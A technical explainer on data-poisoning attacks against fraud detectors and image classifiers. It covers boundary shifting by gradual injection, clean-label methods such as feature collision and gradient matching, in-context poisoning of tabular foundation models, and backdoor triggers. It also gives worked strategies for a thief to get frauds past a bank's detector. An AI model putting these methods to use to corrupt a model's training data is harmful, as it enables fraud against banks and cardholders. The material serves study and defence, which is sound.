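| Exploit | Predicted share needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the edge | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Farthest from the edge | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

In both cases the prediction lies between the share that failed and the share that succeeded, so the formula is accurate under the conditions it assumes. The simulation matched those conditions closely, because the attacker knew the centre's position and the ordinary requests came from a fixed pool, so there was no drift.

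All 20 exploits were within a fifth of the model's radius from its edge. Over such short distances, it makes little difference whether the detector discards old records, and the attacker's share of the traffic mattered far more. If the detector had kept every record, an attacker with full control would have needed less than 10% more injected records to reach the farthest exploit.

Kloft and Laskov argue that an attacker could hardly generate 5% or more of the traffic to a popular website. A website with few visitors lacks this protection, but a large payment system has it. If the system handles 200,000 payments a day, an attacker would have to get 11,000 poisoned payments accepted every day to reach a share of 5.5%.

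Kloft and Laskov show that the results also hold for kernel methods, which compare records as if they had many additional features. A sphere in that larger space can correspond to a complicated region of the original data, so the results aren't limited to circles. However, the ideal poisoned record is a point in the larger space, and there may be no real record that corresponds to it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* describes this as a strong disadvantage. The formulas ignore it and so overestimate what the attacker can do. Kloft and Laskov accept the error because underestimating the attacker would be more dangerous. The results still require a detector with a single centre and a fixed radius. Detectors based on principal components or autoencoders, and most supervised classifiers, don't have that form, so an operator can't apply these limits to them directly.

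## How poisoned records move a classifier's boundary

A supervised classifier's boundary depends on both the records labelled genuine and those labelled fraud. A very simple classifier shows how an attacker can use this. It uses only the amount of a payment, and its boundary lies halfway between the average genuine payment and the average fraudulent one.

Suppose 90 genuine payments average €100 and the known frauds average €900, so the boundary is halfway between them, at €500. A thief who wants to get a €550 fraud accepted sends ten frauds just below the boundary, waits for the bank to retrain, and repeats this twice.

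| Round | Ten accepted frauds, each of | Average payment labelled genuine | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | €100.0 | €500.0 |
| 1 | €499 | €139.9 | €520.0 |
| 2 | €519 | €174.4 | €537.2 |
| 3 | €537 | €204.6 | €552.3 |

The €550 fraud now passes. The original detector would have flagged the payments of €519 and €537, so the thief couldn't have started with them. The payments in each round have to pass the detector's current boundary, and they shift it far enough for the next round's payments to pass.

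If the thief had sent all thirty frauds at €499 before a single update, the boundary would have moved to €549.90, just short of the target. The gradual attack moved it only €2.40 further. The boundary moved mostly because there were so many poisoned records, 25% of the payments labelled genuine. With 90,000 genuine payments instead of 90, the same thirty records at €499 would move the boundary by about seven cents.

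More rounds wouldn't help the thief much either. If the thief always supplied a quarter of the payments labelled genuine, the boundary would settle at about €557, and with a share of 1%, at €502. As with the moving centre in the previous section, the attacker's share limits how far the boundary can move, however long the attack lasts.

### What one record does to a logistic regression

Real classifiers do not simply average each class. Logistic regression, a common choice for fraud, gives every feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1:

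p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Here x is the payment's features and θ is the weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels. Each record pushes the weights in a direction given by its gradient, the slope of its own loss. The push is proportional to −p(x)·x for a record labelled genuine and to (1 − p(x))·x for one labelled fraud. Training ends when the pushes cancel out.

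An ordinary payment with a score of 0.002 barely pushes the boundary, because its label already matches the model's prediction. An accepted fraud with a score of 0.45 pushes 225 times as hard for the same feature values. If the bank flags every payment with a score above t, an accepted fraud can't have a score above t when it arrives, which limits its push. A lower threshold therefore reduces how hard each accepted fraud can push, but causes more false alarms. Someone who could write false labels directly into the bank's database could exceed the threshold's limit by using records with a score of 0.99.

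How far the weights move also depends on how strongly the other records hold them in place. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated this with a technique from classical statistics. An influence function approximates the effect of one training record without retraining the model. If the training set has n records, adding a record z changes the parameters by about

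−(1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The loss on a target record z* changes by about

−(1/n) · ∇L(z*, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

In logistic regression, adding a record x labelled genuine lowers the weighted sum of a target x* by about p(x) · (x*ᵀ H⁻¹ x) / n. The poisoned record therefore has the most effect when its score is high and it shares features with the target. H⁻¹ represents what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other records. Resistance is low in directions where the training data vary little, so a record with a rare feature can have a large effect.

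For example, suppose 100 of a bank's 100,000 payments are first transfers to a foreign account, and 30 of those 100 are frauds. A model that uses only this feature gives such transfers a score of 0.30, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the bank accepts them. A thief then makes ten more, which the bank records as genuine. The formula predicts that the weighted sum for these transfers will fall by 0.143. Exact retraining lowers it by 0.134, which reduces the score to 0.27. Ten frauds recorded as genuine among the other 99,900 payments would lower the weighted sum for those payments by only about 0.0001. The ten foreign transfers don't change the score of any domestic payment.

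If the model also uses the amount, the thief could send small foreign transfers, which pass because they are small. These transfers would reduce the weight the model gives to a transfer being foreign, so a larger one might then pass too.

Koh and Liang tested the approximation on a logistic regression for handwritten digits by removing single training records and retraining the model. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. The theory assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum. It also describes small changes in a record's weight, so it becomes less reliable when an attacker adds many records at once.

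### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

An influence function estimates what a given record does. An attacker has the opposite problem of finding the records that would produce a desired change. Researchers usually write this as two nested optimisations:

choose P to maximise A(θ_P), where θ_P minimises the training loss on D ∪ P

D is the clean data, P is the set of poisoned records, and A is a measure of the attacker's success, such as the chance that a chosen fraud goes undetected. The inner problem is the bank's ordinary training. The outer problem is hard because every change to P changes the trained model.

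*Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2012 attack on support vector machines as the first systematic version. These classifiers place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest records of both classes. In 2015, Mei and Zhu extended the approach to other classifiers with a convex loss (one without separate local minima). In both cases, the attacker can replace the inner problem of training the classifier with the conditions its solution must satisfy, and then improve the poisoned records step by step.

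In a gradual attack on a bank, every record in P must also pass the detector in use when it arrives, a condition these formulations leave out. The attacker then faces a series of such problems, one for each retraining, and the solution to each determines which records are available for the next.

Muñoz-González and colleagues studied a related restriction, in which poisoned records must resemble genuine training data. They trained one neural network to generate poisoned records and another to recognise them. In a test with two overlapping groups of points, a generator trained to balance damage against concealment placed its records near the decision boundary, where the groups overlap. When concealment was not required, it placed them far outside both groups. The researchers found that very cautious attacks did little damage, while outlier filters could remove most of the records from very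 aggressive attacks.

An attacker can also aim for a complete set of model parameters instead of one wrong verdict. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for convex models in which the distance to the desired model shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of poisoned records. Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many records. The method chooses the records one by one, but the bank doesn't have to retrain after each one.

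### Why sparse regions change first

The classifier at the start of this section depends on averages over all payments, while a decision tree or nearest-neighbour classifier classifies a payment mainly by the records close to it. This difference matters a great deal to an attacker who can poison only a few records.

Suppose the largest of the 90 genuine payments was €300 and the smallest known fraud was €700. A decision tree that splits payments by amount would typically set the boundary at €500, the middle of the gap. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each payment the label of the most similar training record, would have the same boundary. If a fraudulent payment of €499 is accepted and recorded as genuine, the gap narrows to between €499 and €700, and the boundary moves to €599.50.

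| Poisoned records | Boundary between class averages | Tree split or nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| None | €500.0 | €500.0 |
| One at €499 | €502.2 | €599.5 |
| Thirty at €499, one update | €549.9 | €599.5 |
| Three rounds of ten, just below each model's current boundary | €552.3 | €674.5 |
| Thirty at €499 among 90,000 genuine payments, one update | €500.1 | €599.5 |

For the tree and the nearest-neighbour classifier, one poisoned record per round would move the boundary as far as ten. The number of genuine payments elsewhere makes no difference, because none of them lie in the gap. But the boundary can't pass the known fraud at €700 while that record stays in the training data.

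Real data are less favourable to the attacker. Genuine payments and frauds overlap, and banks can require a minimum number of records in each leaf (the group of payments at the end of a branch) so that no split depends on a single record. But a leaf can still be small. If one contains 12 frauds and 4 genuine payments, adding nine records labelled genuine changes its majority from fraud to genuine. Those nine records would make up 0.009% of a retraining window of 100,000 payments.

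A single tree would flag every payment in that leaf, so the thief couldn't get the nine records accepted. A random forest, however, can accept a payment that some of its trees classify as fraud. Suppose 45 of 100 trees classify a payment as fraud and the bank flags payments only if more than half do. The payment passes, and the bank stores it as genuine. At the next refit, it counts as a genuine example in the regions where those 45 trees had predicted fraud. A few such records can change some of the trees' predictions, and a similar payment that 53 trees would have classified as fraud may then pass.

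Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, explain why changing a training label usually alters only a small, deep part of a decision tree. The training algorithm chooses each split by its information gain, a measure of how well the split separates the two classes. At the top of the tree, this calculation uses all the records, so one changed label is unlikely to alter the split. Further down, each split depends on fewer records, so one label has more effect. In one of their small examples, changing a single label reduces a split's information gain from 0.16 to 0.05, and another split may then replace it.

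Trees are also harder to attack by calculation, because they have no gradient for the attacker to follow. Trying every set of ten labels among 1,000 records would take about 2.6 × 10²³ attempts. Calzavara and colleagues saved time by retraining only the part of the tree that a changed label affects. Their attacker knew everything about the training process and could change up to 10% of the labels. On a spam data set, the attack reduced the F1 score from 0.92 to 0.70. However, this attacker controlled labels and aimed to make the classifier worse in general, so the result is weak evidence about a thief who wants one kind of payment to pass.

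Boosted trees, which many fraud teams use, should also react to local clusters. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If twenty accepted frauds labelled genuine all have a fraud score of 0.4, each has an error of 0.4 in the same direction, and a later tree can reduce these errors by giving the cluster its own leaf. This follows from how boosting works, but Calzavara and colleagues left experiments on boosted trees to future work and noted that researchers have hardly studied targeted attacks on tree ensembles.

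Better measurements exist for neural networks. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues attacked groups of similar records and measured how much error rose inside and outside the group. In one image experiment, 126 poisoned records in a training set of about 25,000 led to a 74% error rate on the chosen group, while accuracy on other images stayed similar.

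The tests on census data used tables with features such as education and occupation, which are closer to bank records. A small neural network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When the attacker added as many poisoned records as the chosen group contained, the error in the worst-affected group rose by 47 percentage points. The average rise across the ten worst-affected groups was 15 points. The error would rise less in a typical group, because these groups were the most vulnerable. The attacker also chose the labels and did not have to get any record past a detector.

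Jagielski and colleagues found that the damage stays local only if the model can separate the chosen group from the rest. If similar genuine and fraudulent payments surround the thief's target, moving the boundary there will change the verdicts on those payments too. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, this kind of attack is unavoidable for models that base each prediction on nearby records. If a nearest-neighbour classifier can learn a rare genuine pattern from a few examples, it can also learn a false one that way.

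### How many records change one prediction

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) generalized this connection between learning and poisoning in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjectured that if the most efficient learning method needs m clean records to get a particular prediction right, no method trained on n records can tolerate more than about n/m poisoned ones. When 1/m of the data is poisoned, a random sample of m records contains one poisoned record on average, so the learner can no longer rely on a sample of the size it needs.

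With 100,000 records, a common pattern that takes 100 examples to learn could withstand roughly 1,000 poisoned records, while a rare one that takes 5,000 examples could withstand about 20. The conjecture leaves out constant factors, so only the proportions are meaningful. Wang and colleagues proved it for several simple problems, including one in which the learner must memorise every input separately and one in which each class forms a round cloud of points. The attacker they model can also delete clean records, which a thief can't do.

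Other theoretical work covers attackers who know the target in advance. How often they can force a mistake depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that a family of models can label in every possible combination. For example, a family that can learn a separate verdict for each of 1,000 kinds of payment has d = 1,000. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) showed that learning remains possible if the poisoned share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. If the share stays constant, the attacker may be able to force errors on almost every target.

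Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that if some model in the family fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is proportional to d·ν. The attacker can do more damage when no model fits perfectly, as in fraud detection. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the best learner's additional error is then about √(d·ν).

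| Poisoning share ν, with d = 1,000 | Records in 100,000 | A perfect model exists: d·ν | No perfect model: √(d·ν) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The table omits constant and logarithmic factors, so the percentages are only rough guides. They are also for worst-case data, so a bank's real payments may be easier to protect.

The factor d appears because the attacker can concentrate on one kind of payment. Chornomaz and colleagues compare the problem to predicting tosses of d different coins. Each coin supplies about n/d of the records, so an attacker who can change a share ν of all records can instead change a share d·ν of one coin's records. In the second row of the table, ten poisoned records are 0.01% of the whole data set but 10% of the hundred records for one kind of payment.

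The square root comes from cases where both outcomes are almost equally likely. Suppose a coin comes up heads with a probability close to ½. A good learner must predict tails if that probability is below ½ − √ν and heads if it is above ½ + √ν, so its prediction must switch from tails to heads within a range of 2√ν. The attacker can shift the apparent probability by ν, and about 1/√ν such shifts cover the range. At least one of them must therefore change the learner's chance of predicting heads by about √ν. An attacker who picks a coin whose probability lies at that shift can cause about √ν extra error.

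A learner that always gives the same answer to the same data does even worse on such cases. If 10,000 records are labelled by tossing a fair coin, the number of heads usually lies within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who changes 100 records (1%) can almost always decide which side has the majority. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this by choosing the learner's model partly at random, with better-fitting models more likely to be chosen. Most bank detectors do not use this kind of random choice to produce their verdicts.

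In all these results, the attacker chooses records and labels freely. Having to get each record past the current detector can only make the attack harder. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) also reports that success rates differed substantially among attacks on 100 aeroplane images from the same data set. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular fraud would pass.

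### When records arrive in sequence

A model that the bank refits from scratch depends on which records are in the window but usually not on their order. Some models instead learn continuously and adjust their weights after every record:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − γ_k · (gradient of the loss on record k)

The learning rate γ_k sets the size of each adjustment. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied attacks on such models. Their attacker knows the whole stream of records in advance and may change at most K of them, within fixed limits on the feature values. In one version the attacker wants to damage only the final model, and in the other, the model at every step.

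When a classifier updates on records in sequence, a poisoned record's effect depends on its position in that sequence. With a constant learning rate, later updates gradually overwrite the effect. If each update keeps 99% of the effect of earlier records, 37% remains after 100 updates and less than 1% after 500. With a learning rate that falls quickly, later updates may be too small to undo an early change.

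Wang and Chaudhuri tested this with streams of 400 records from four data sets, including spam and images of clothing. Attacks on the final model mostly changed records near the end of the stream when the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, and records near the start when it fell quickly. Attacks on the model at every step concentrated on early records or spread their changes over the stream. The best attacks did more damage than one that ignored the order of the records or one that only reversed labels.

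Models with a quickly falling learning rate were the most vulnerable, and the final model was easier to damage than the whole sequence of models. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that both depend too heavily on a few records. They suggest averaging the weights over many steps, but did not test this.

Their attacker plans everything in advance. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* instead considers an attacker who adapts to each update, and calculates an upper limit on the average long-run damage to a linear classifier. The limit depends on the learning rate and on regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small and gradually reduces the effect of old records. In image experiments with 1% to 5% poisoned data, the damage from every attack the researchers tried stayed below the calculated limits. Poorly chosen settings made the model much easier to damage.

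These experiments measured general damage and kept the limits on the poisoned records fixed as the model changed, whereas a thief's limits change with each update because the update changes which payments pass. The experiments show that timing and adaptation can help an attacker, but they therefore don't measure how much a thief would gain by working towards a target in stages.

### Gradual injection compared with a single batch

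Gradual injection helps most when the detector's boundary depends only on nearby records and the attacker can't yet get the most useful records accepted. In the example with the gap, no number of payments below €500 could move the tree's boundary past €600 in one update, but three rounds with one payment each moved it to €674.5. The boundary stays there even if the payments at €499 and €599 drop out of the retraining window, as long as the one at €649 remains. When the boundary depends on class averages, every poisoned record that drops out weakens the attack.

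A thief may also have to spread payments out because many in one day would look suspicious. In that case, a gradual attack may be the only way to get enough records accepted, though it is no more powerful than a sudden one with the same number of records.

An attacker who can insert any record with any label does not need to work in stages. A bank that refits its detector from scratch gets the same model whether the poisoned records in the window arrived in one day or over a month. In the example with class averages, thirty payments of €900 falsely labelled genuine would move the boundary straight to €600. A single batch can also be enough if the target is close to the boundary, since one payment of €499 lets a €550 fraud past the tree after one update.

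Waiting between rounds also gives the bank more time to block defrauded cards. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes measuring attacks by how early they start and how long they last, because an attacker can often add more records but can't backdate them. If a bank waits seven days before it treats a payment as genuine, the three rounds at the start of this section take at least three weeks, compared with one week for a single batch. Judging by the card data described earlier, the bank would have blocked most defrauded cards before the third week.

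The thief can end up worse off than before the attack if the bank discovers the fraud. Suppose the bank knows of ten frauds averaging €900 and then finds out that the ten payments of €499 from the first round were also fraudulent. Once it corrects their labels, the average fraud falls to €699.50 and the boundary drops to about €400, which is €100 lower than before the attack.

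## Poisoned records with correct labels

In the averaging classifier from the previous section, 90 genuine payments average €100, the known frauds average €900, and the boundary is halfway between, at €500. Suppose an attacker uses their own card to make ten honest purchases of €1,200 each. The detector flags them, an investigator phones, and the attacker truthfully confirms each one. The bank therefore labels them genuine. This raises the average genuine payment to €210 and the boundary to €555, so the detector no longer flags a €550 fraud on somebody else's card.

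All ten labels are correct. The error arises because training relies on the data being a representative sample of honest spending, and the attacker chose these purchases to skew it.

Correct labels also remove the restriction that makes other attacks gradual. An accepted fraud has to fall on the side of the current boundary that the detector treats as genuine, but an honest purchase keeps its label even if the detector flags it. In the previous section, the decision tree's boundary lay between a €300 genuine payment and a €700 fraud. One honest purchase of €600 would move that boundary to €650 at the next refit, while accepted frauds needed two rounds to move it as far. But the attacker has to pay for the purchases and steals nothing until the final fraud.

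Nearly all research on clean-label poisoning uses pictures instead of payments.

### Feature collision

A neural network for pictures works in two stages. Its earlier layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, the picture's learned features, and its last layer separates the classes with a straight boundary in the space of those features. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used the gap between pixels and learned features. Their attacker picks a target picture *t*, say a fish, and wants the network to call it a dog. The attacker also picks a base picture *b*, an ordinary photograph of a dog, and searches for the picture *x* that minimises

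‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of learned features. The first term is small when the network gives *x* almost the same features as the fish. The second is small when the pixels of *x* stay close to those of the dog, so a person still labels the picture "dog". The number β sets the weight of the second term.

The current network would classify the resulting picture as a fish. Retraining corrects this by moving the boundary until the picture lies on the dog side. The real fish has nearly the same features, so it usually ends up on the dog side too, although it was never in the training data.

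Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on a network whose earlier layers were frozen, so that retraining changed only the last layer. One poisoned picture among 1,801 changed how the network classified the target in all 1,099 trials. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, while accuracy on other pictures fell by about 0.2% from 99.5%. Koh and Liang had reached a 57% success rate on the same task with influence functions. The perfect score was partly due to the test, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training pictures, and so could fit every picture, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally achievable.

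A single poisoned picture failed when retraining could change all the layers. The network adjusted its early layers until the poisoned picture had the features of its own class again, and the target stayed in its original class. To prevent this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target, at up to 30% opacity, into each of 50 different base pictures. That attack made a network call a chosen bird a dog about 60% of the time. When the goal was to make the network call aeroplanes frogs, the attack worked on 53% of randomly chosen targets and 70% of those the network had been least sure about. In these trials, retraining changed the target's features so that it landed among the wrong class, while the boundary hardly moved. The network still started from pretrained weights rather than from scratch.

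### Surrounding the target

Two networks compute different features for the same picture, so a collision in one may not be a collision in the other. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore used several poisoned pictures that surround the target in feature space. Their method, Convex Polytope, relies on the fact that if a linear classifier assigns a set of points to one class, it also assigns every weighted average of those points to that class.

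For example, the linear classifier from the first section flags a payment when *a* + 2*n* is more than 10, where *a* is the amount relative to the customer's average and *n* is the number of payments that day, so it flags a payment at (4, 4). Suppose an attacker makes honest payments at (2, 6) and (6, 2). If the retrained classifier passes both, it must also pass (4, 4), which is halfway between them, because the boundary is still a straight line.

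The current line passes (6, 2) but flags (2, 6). It must flag at least one of them, because a linear detector that passes two records also passes everything between them, including the target. An attacker who relies on accepted fraud therefore can't surround a flagged target against a linear detector, but one who makes honest payments can. The guarantee also requires the retrained classifier to classify every poisoned record correctly. Zhu and colleagues trained their victim models until they fitted all the training data, but a fraud detector seldom fits all of its data because genuine payments and frauds overlap.

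Zhu and colleagues added five poisoned pictures to a training set of 500 and attacked eight network designs with frozen early layers. The feature collision attack never worked more than half the time on any design, while the Convex Polytope attack worked about half the time or more on most of them. When retraining could change all the layers, Convex Polytope almost never worked until the researchers surrounded the target in several layers at once. It then succeeded more than 60% of the time on designs the attacker had used to make the poisoned pictures, but remained weak against one very different design.

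Convex Polytope stops improving as soon as the target is just inside the surrounding shape, so a small difference between networks can put it outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) gives every poisoned picture equal weight, which places the target at the centre. With *k* poisoned pictures, the attacker minimises the distance between f(t) and the average of f(x₁), …, f(x_k). With 500 training pictures, the success rate rose from 28% with three poisoned pictures to 58% with ten. The attacker had trained practice networks on the same pictures as the victim's feature extractor. When the two sets had no pictures in common, both polytope methods succeeded only 20% to 25% of the time.

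### Matching gradients

None of these methods works well on a network that somebody trains from scratch, because its features don't exist until training produces them. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, aimed at the training process instead of the features. As the previous section described, each training record pushes the model's weights in a direction given by its gradient. The attacker would like to insert the target itself with the wrong label, which would push the weights towards the wrong verdict. Since that label would be false, the attacker alters some correctly labelled pictures so that their combined push has the same direction. The method minimises

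1 − cos(g_target, g_poison)

where g_target is the gradient of the target with the label the attacker wants, and g_poison is the sum of the gradients of the poisoned pictures with their correct labels. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. Every training step that improves the fit to the poisoned pictures then also brings the model closer to misclassifying the target.

In logistic regression, a record labelled genuine lowers the weights of the features it contains. If the attacker's target is a large foreign payment, labelling one genuine would lower the weights for "large" and "foreign". Two honest payments, one large and domestic and the other small and foreign, would lower the same weights, although neither closely resembles the target. A decision tree can resist this because it can put large foreign payments in a separate leaf that neither honest payment reaches.

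Geiping and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They altered 1% of the training pictures, changing each colour value by at most 16 out of 255. On a common 18-layer network, gradient matching changed how the network classified the target 90% of the time. When they used the goals of Bullseye Polytope and feature collision in the same procedure, the attack succeeded 4% and 1% of the time. On ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures, altering 0.05% of them succeeded 80% of the time. They also uploaded a poisoned collection to a commercial Google service whose model they couldn't inspect. The wrong class came first in one of five runs and was among the top five answers in all of them.

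### How far success depends on the setup

Published success rates vary widely, partly because researchers tested under different conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated earlier experiments and then changed one condition at a time. Under conditions close to the original ones, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and Convex Polytope 88%. Training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the pictures, which is ordinary practice, cut these rates to 51% and 19%. When the researchers mirrored the target, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time. Some poisoned pictures weren't clean-label in any useful sense, including a photograph of a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable.

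The researchers then tested the attacks under common rules on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training pictures poisoned and 100 trials for each figure:

| Attack | Frozen early layers, network known to the attacker | Frozen early layers, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
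| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

When the early layers were frozen, the attacker's knowledge of the network mattered more than the choice of method. The ranking of methods also depends on the data. On a different image dataset, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of 25 trials against a network trained from scratch, and gradient matching succeeded in 32%. Schwarzschild and colleagues found no consistent trend in attack success when they enlarged the training set and kept the poisoned share at 1%, so a defender can't judge how dangerous an attack is from the share alone.

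Later work has focused on targets that the attacker can't predict exactly. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed that poisoned data made by gradient matching from one view of a car usually fails when the network later receives a photograph from another angle. They matched the size of the gradients as well as their direction, and reached a success rate of about 55% when the background and lighting varied. A fraudster would have a similar difficulty, because the features of a planned fraud depend partly on what the victim does in the meantime.

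The basic methods have changed little. *SAGE* (2026), a study of cleaning poisoned training data, still uses feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching to represent clean-label attacks. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that clean-label attackers typically need more elaborate optimisation, more knowledge of the model, or substitute data to practise on.

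### From pictures to payments

There seems to be no published experiment in which an attacker's correctly labelled payments get a chosen fraud past a fraud detector. The argument that such attacks could work rests on experiments with images, simple examples like the ones above, and a few studies of tabular data that use false labels or alter the target.

An attacker can change a payment more than a picture without making its label false. A picture's label depends on what it looks like, so the attacker can change it only slightly. A payment's label depends on who authorised it, so an honest purchase remains genuine even if every recorded field matches a typical fraud. The attacker would therefore not need the second term of the feature-collision formula and could concentrate on making the record resemble the target.

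But resembling the target is much harder with payments than with images. An attacker can change a pixel in tiny steps but has to replace a merchant category outright. Many models store such a field as a set of yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which can be "yes". Tajalli, Koffas and Picek point out in *CatBack* (2025) that a change that switches on several of these columns would stand out immediately, as would a number outside a field's usual range. The attacker can influence fields the bank calculates, such as 30-day averages, only through real payments.

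Decision trees split on the recorded fields rather than on learned features, so there is no hidden space in which two dissimilar payments could collide. The nearest equivalent is a shared leaf. If a leaf contains all foreign transfers above €400 to new payees, the tree classifies a €450 transfer and a €3,000 transfer the same way, and honest transfers of €450 could change the classification of both. In a random forest, however, the two would have to share leaves in many trees, and each refit can choose new splits that separate them.

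A bank that refits a random forest or boosted trees on each new window has no frozen layers, so the high success rates against frozen networks are weak evidence that the attack would work there. The results for networks trained from scratch are a closer match, and those attacks altered between 0.05% and 1% of the training pictures. For a company that handles 200,000 payments a day and trains on eight days of data, these shares would amount to 800 to 16,000 purchases. Poisoning a model of a single customer would take far fewer, but the attacker would have to add honest payments to the victim's own history.

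### False copies in a model that reads its examples

Some detectors can use new data without retraining. A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on many artificial tables. To classify a new row, it takes a set of labelled rows, called its context, and predicts the label in a single step. If the context comes from a table that staff or customers keep adding to, a poisoned row can affect the next prediction.

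In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested the simplest attack on two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN. The attacker can write to the table that supplies the context and knows the target row's fields in advance, but needs no access to the model. The attacker replaces one to five of the context's rows, which number at most 2,400, with exact copies of the target that carry the wrong label. For comparison, Alparslan trained three ordinary models on the same poisoned rows.

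These poisoned rows have false labels, so the experiment does not test clean-label poisoning. For comparison, Alparslan also tested the same copies with the true label. These true-label copies turned a correct prediction into a wrong one for only one target row across all the data sets, models and numbers of copies. A single true-label copy also corrected about four fifths of the predictions that the foundation models had got wrong.

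One of the 30 data sets consisted of credit-card payments. The table shows how often the attack reversed a prediction that had been correct:

| Model | One false copy | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 55% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| TabPFN | 63% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 4% | 12% | 28% | 56% |

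As the previous section suggests, an exact copy changed the tree models far more easily than logistic regression. All the models used their default settings, which make each tree in the random forest keep splitting until every leaf contains only one class. Requiring larger leaves would probably make the forest harder to change.

These figures are weak evidence about fraud because they come from 30 target payments, only five of which were frauds. The random forest, CatBoost and logistic regression each classified 25 of the 30 correctly before the attack, the same number a model would get right by classifying every payment as genuine. Most of the reversals, and possibly all of them for these three models, therefore caused genuine payments to be classified as fraud, whereas a thief wants fraud to be classified as genuine.

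The study still has some relevance to correct labels because a model receives only the fields and the label, not the truth about who made the payment. If an attacker could make an honest purchase that matched a planned fraud in every field, the bank would store the same kind of row that Alparslan inserted, and its label would be true. Alparslan's attacker copies the row directly, whereas a cardholder would have to reproduce every field through real payments.

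TabPFN takes a weighted vote among the context rows, so a false copy can reverse a prediction without holding most of the weight itself. Averaged over all the data sets, when one false copy reversed a prediction, it held 31% of the weight, while the share held by the other rows of the wrong class rose to 45%, about four times its usual level. In TabICL, the copy shifted the model's internal representation of the target towards the wrong class. Because these models have learned features, an attacker might find a row that looks different from the target but lies close to it inside the model, which would be a real counterpart to feature collision for tabular data. Alparslan did not test this, and notes that building such a row from the model's gradients would require knowledge of the model.

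Exact copies are easy to find. Alparslan checked before each prediction whether the context contained a row with the same fields as the new one. The check flagged every target row under attack. Without an attack, it flagged 0.1% of the credit-card payments and 2% of rows on average across all the data sets. Because it ignores the labels, it would also catch an honest purchase that exactly matched a later fraud, but it would miss one that differed by a cent.

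### Hidden triggers

In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to react to a trigger, a pattern that they later add to whatever they want misclassified. Without the trigger, the same fraud still raises an alarm. The attacks described so far move the decision boundary so that the target passes without any added pattern.

CatBack plants such a trigger in tables. Its attacker has full access to the training data, makes the same change to a selection of records and gives them a false label. To calculate an effective change, the method first turns categories into numbers according to how common they are. If a field contains "grocery" 901 times, "travel" 451 times and "jewellery" once, the three become 0, 0.5 and 1. The attacker can then use gradients to adjust these otherwise discrete fields, and convert the result back into categories afterwards. Tajalli and colleagues report success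 rates of up to 100% on five data sets, with boosted trees as well as neural networks. The method doesn't help an attacker who can only make payments and can't access the stored data.

Feature collision can also plant a trigger without false labels, as *DRL-CLBA* (2026) does for speech recordings. For numerical records, *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes an attack on a model that several network nodes train together. The attacker keeps the "benign" label on some records but replaces chosen fields with values typical of extreme malicious records. Accuracy on unaltered data stayed nearly constant, and the attack succeeded more often when the attacker controlled more nodes.

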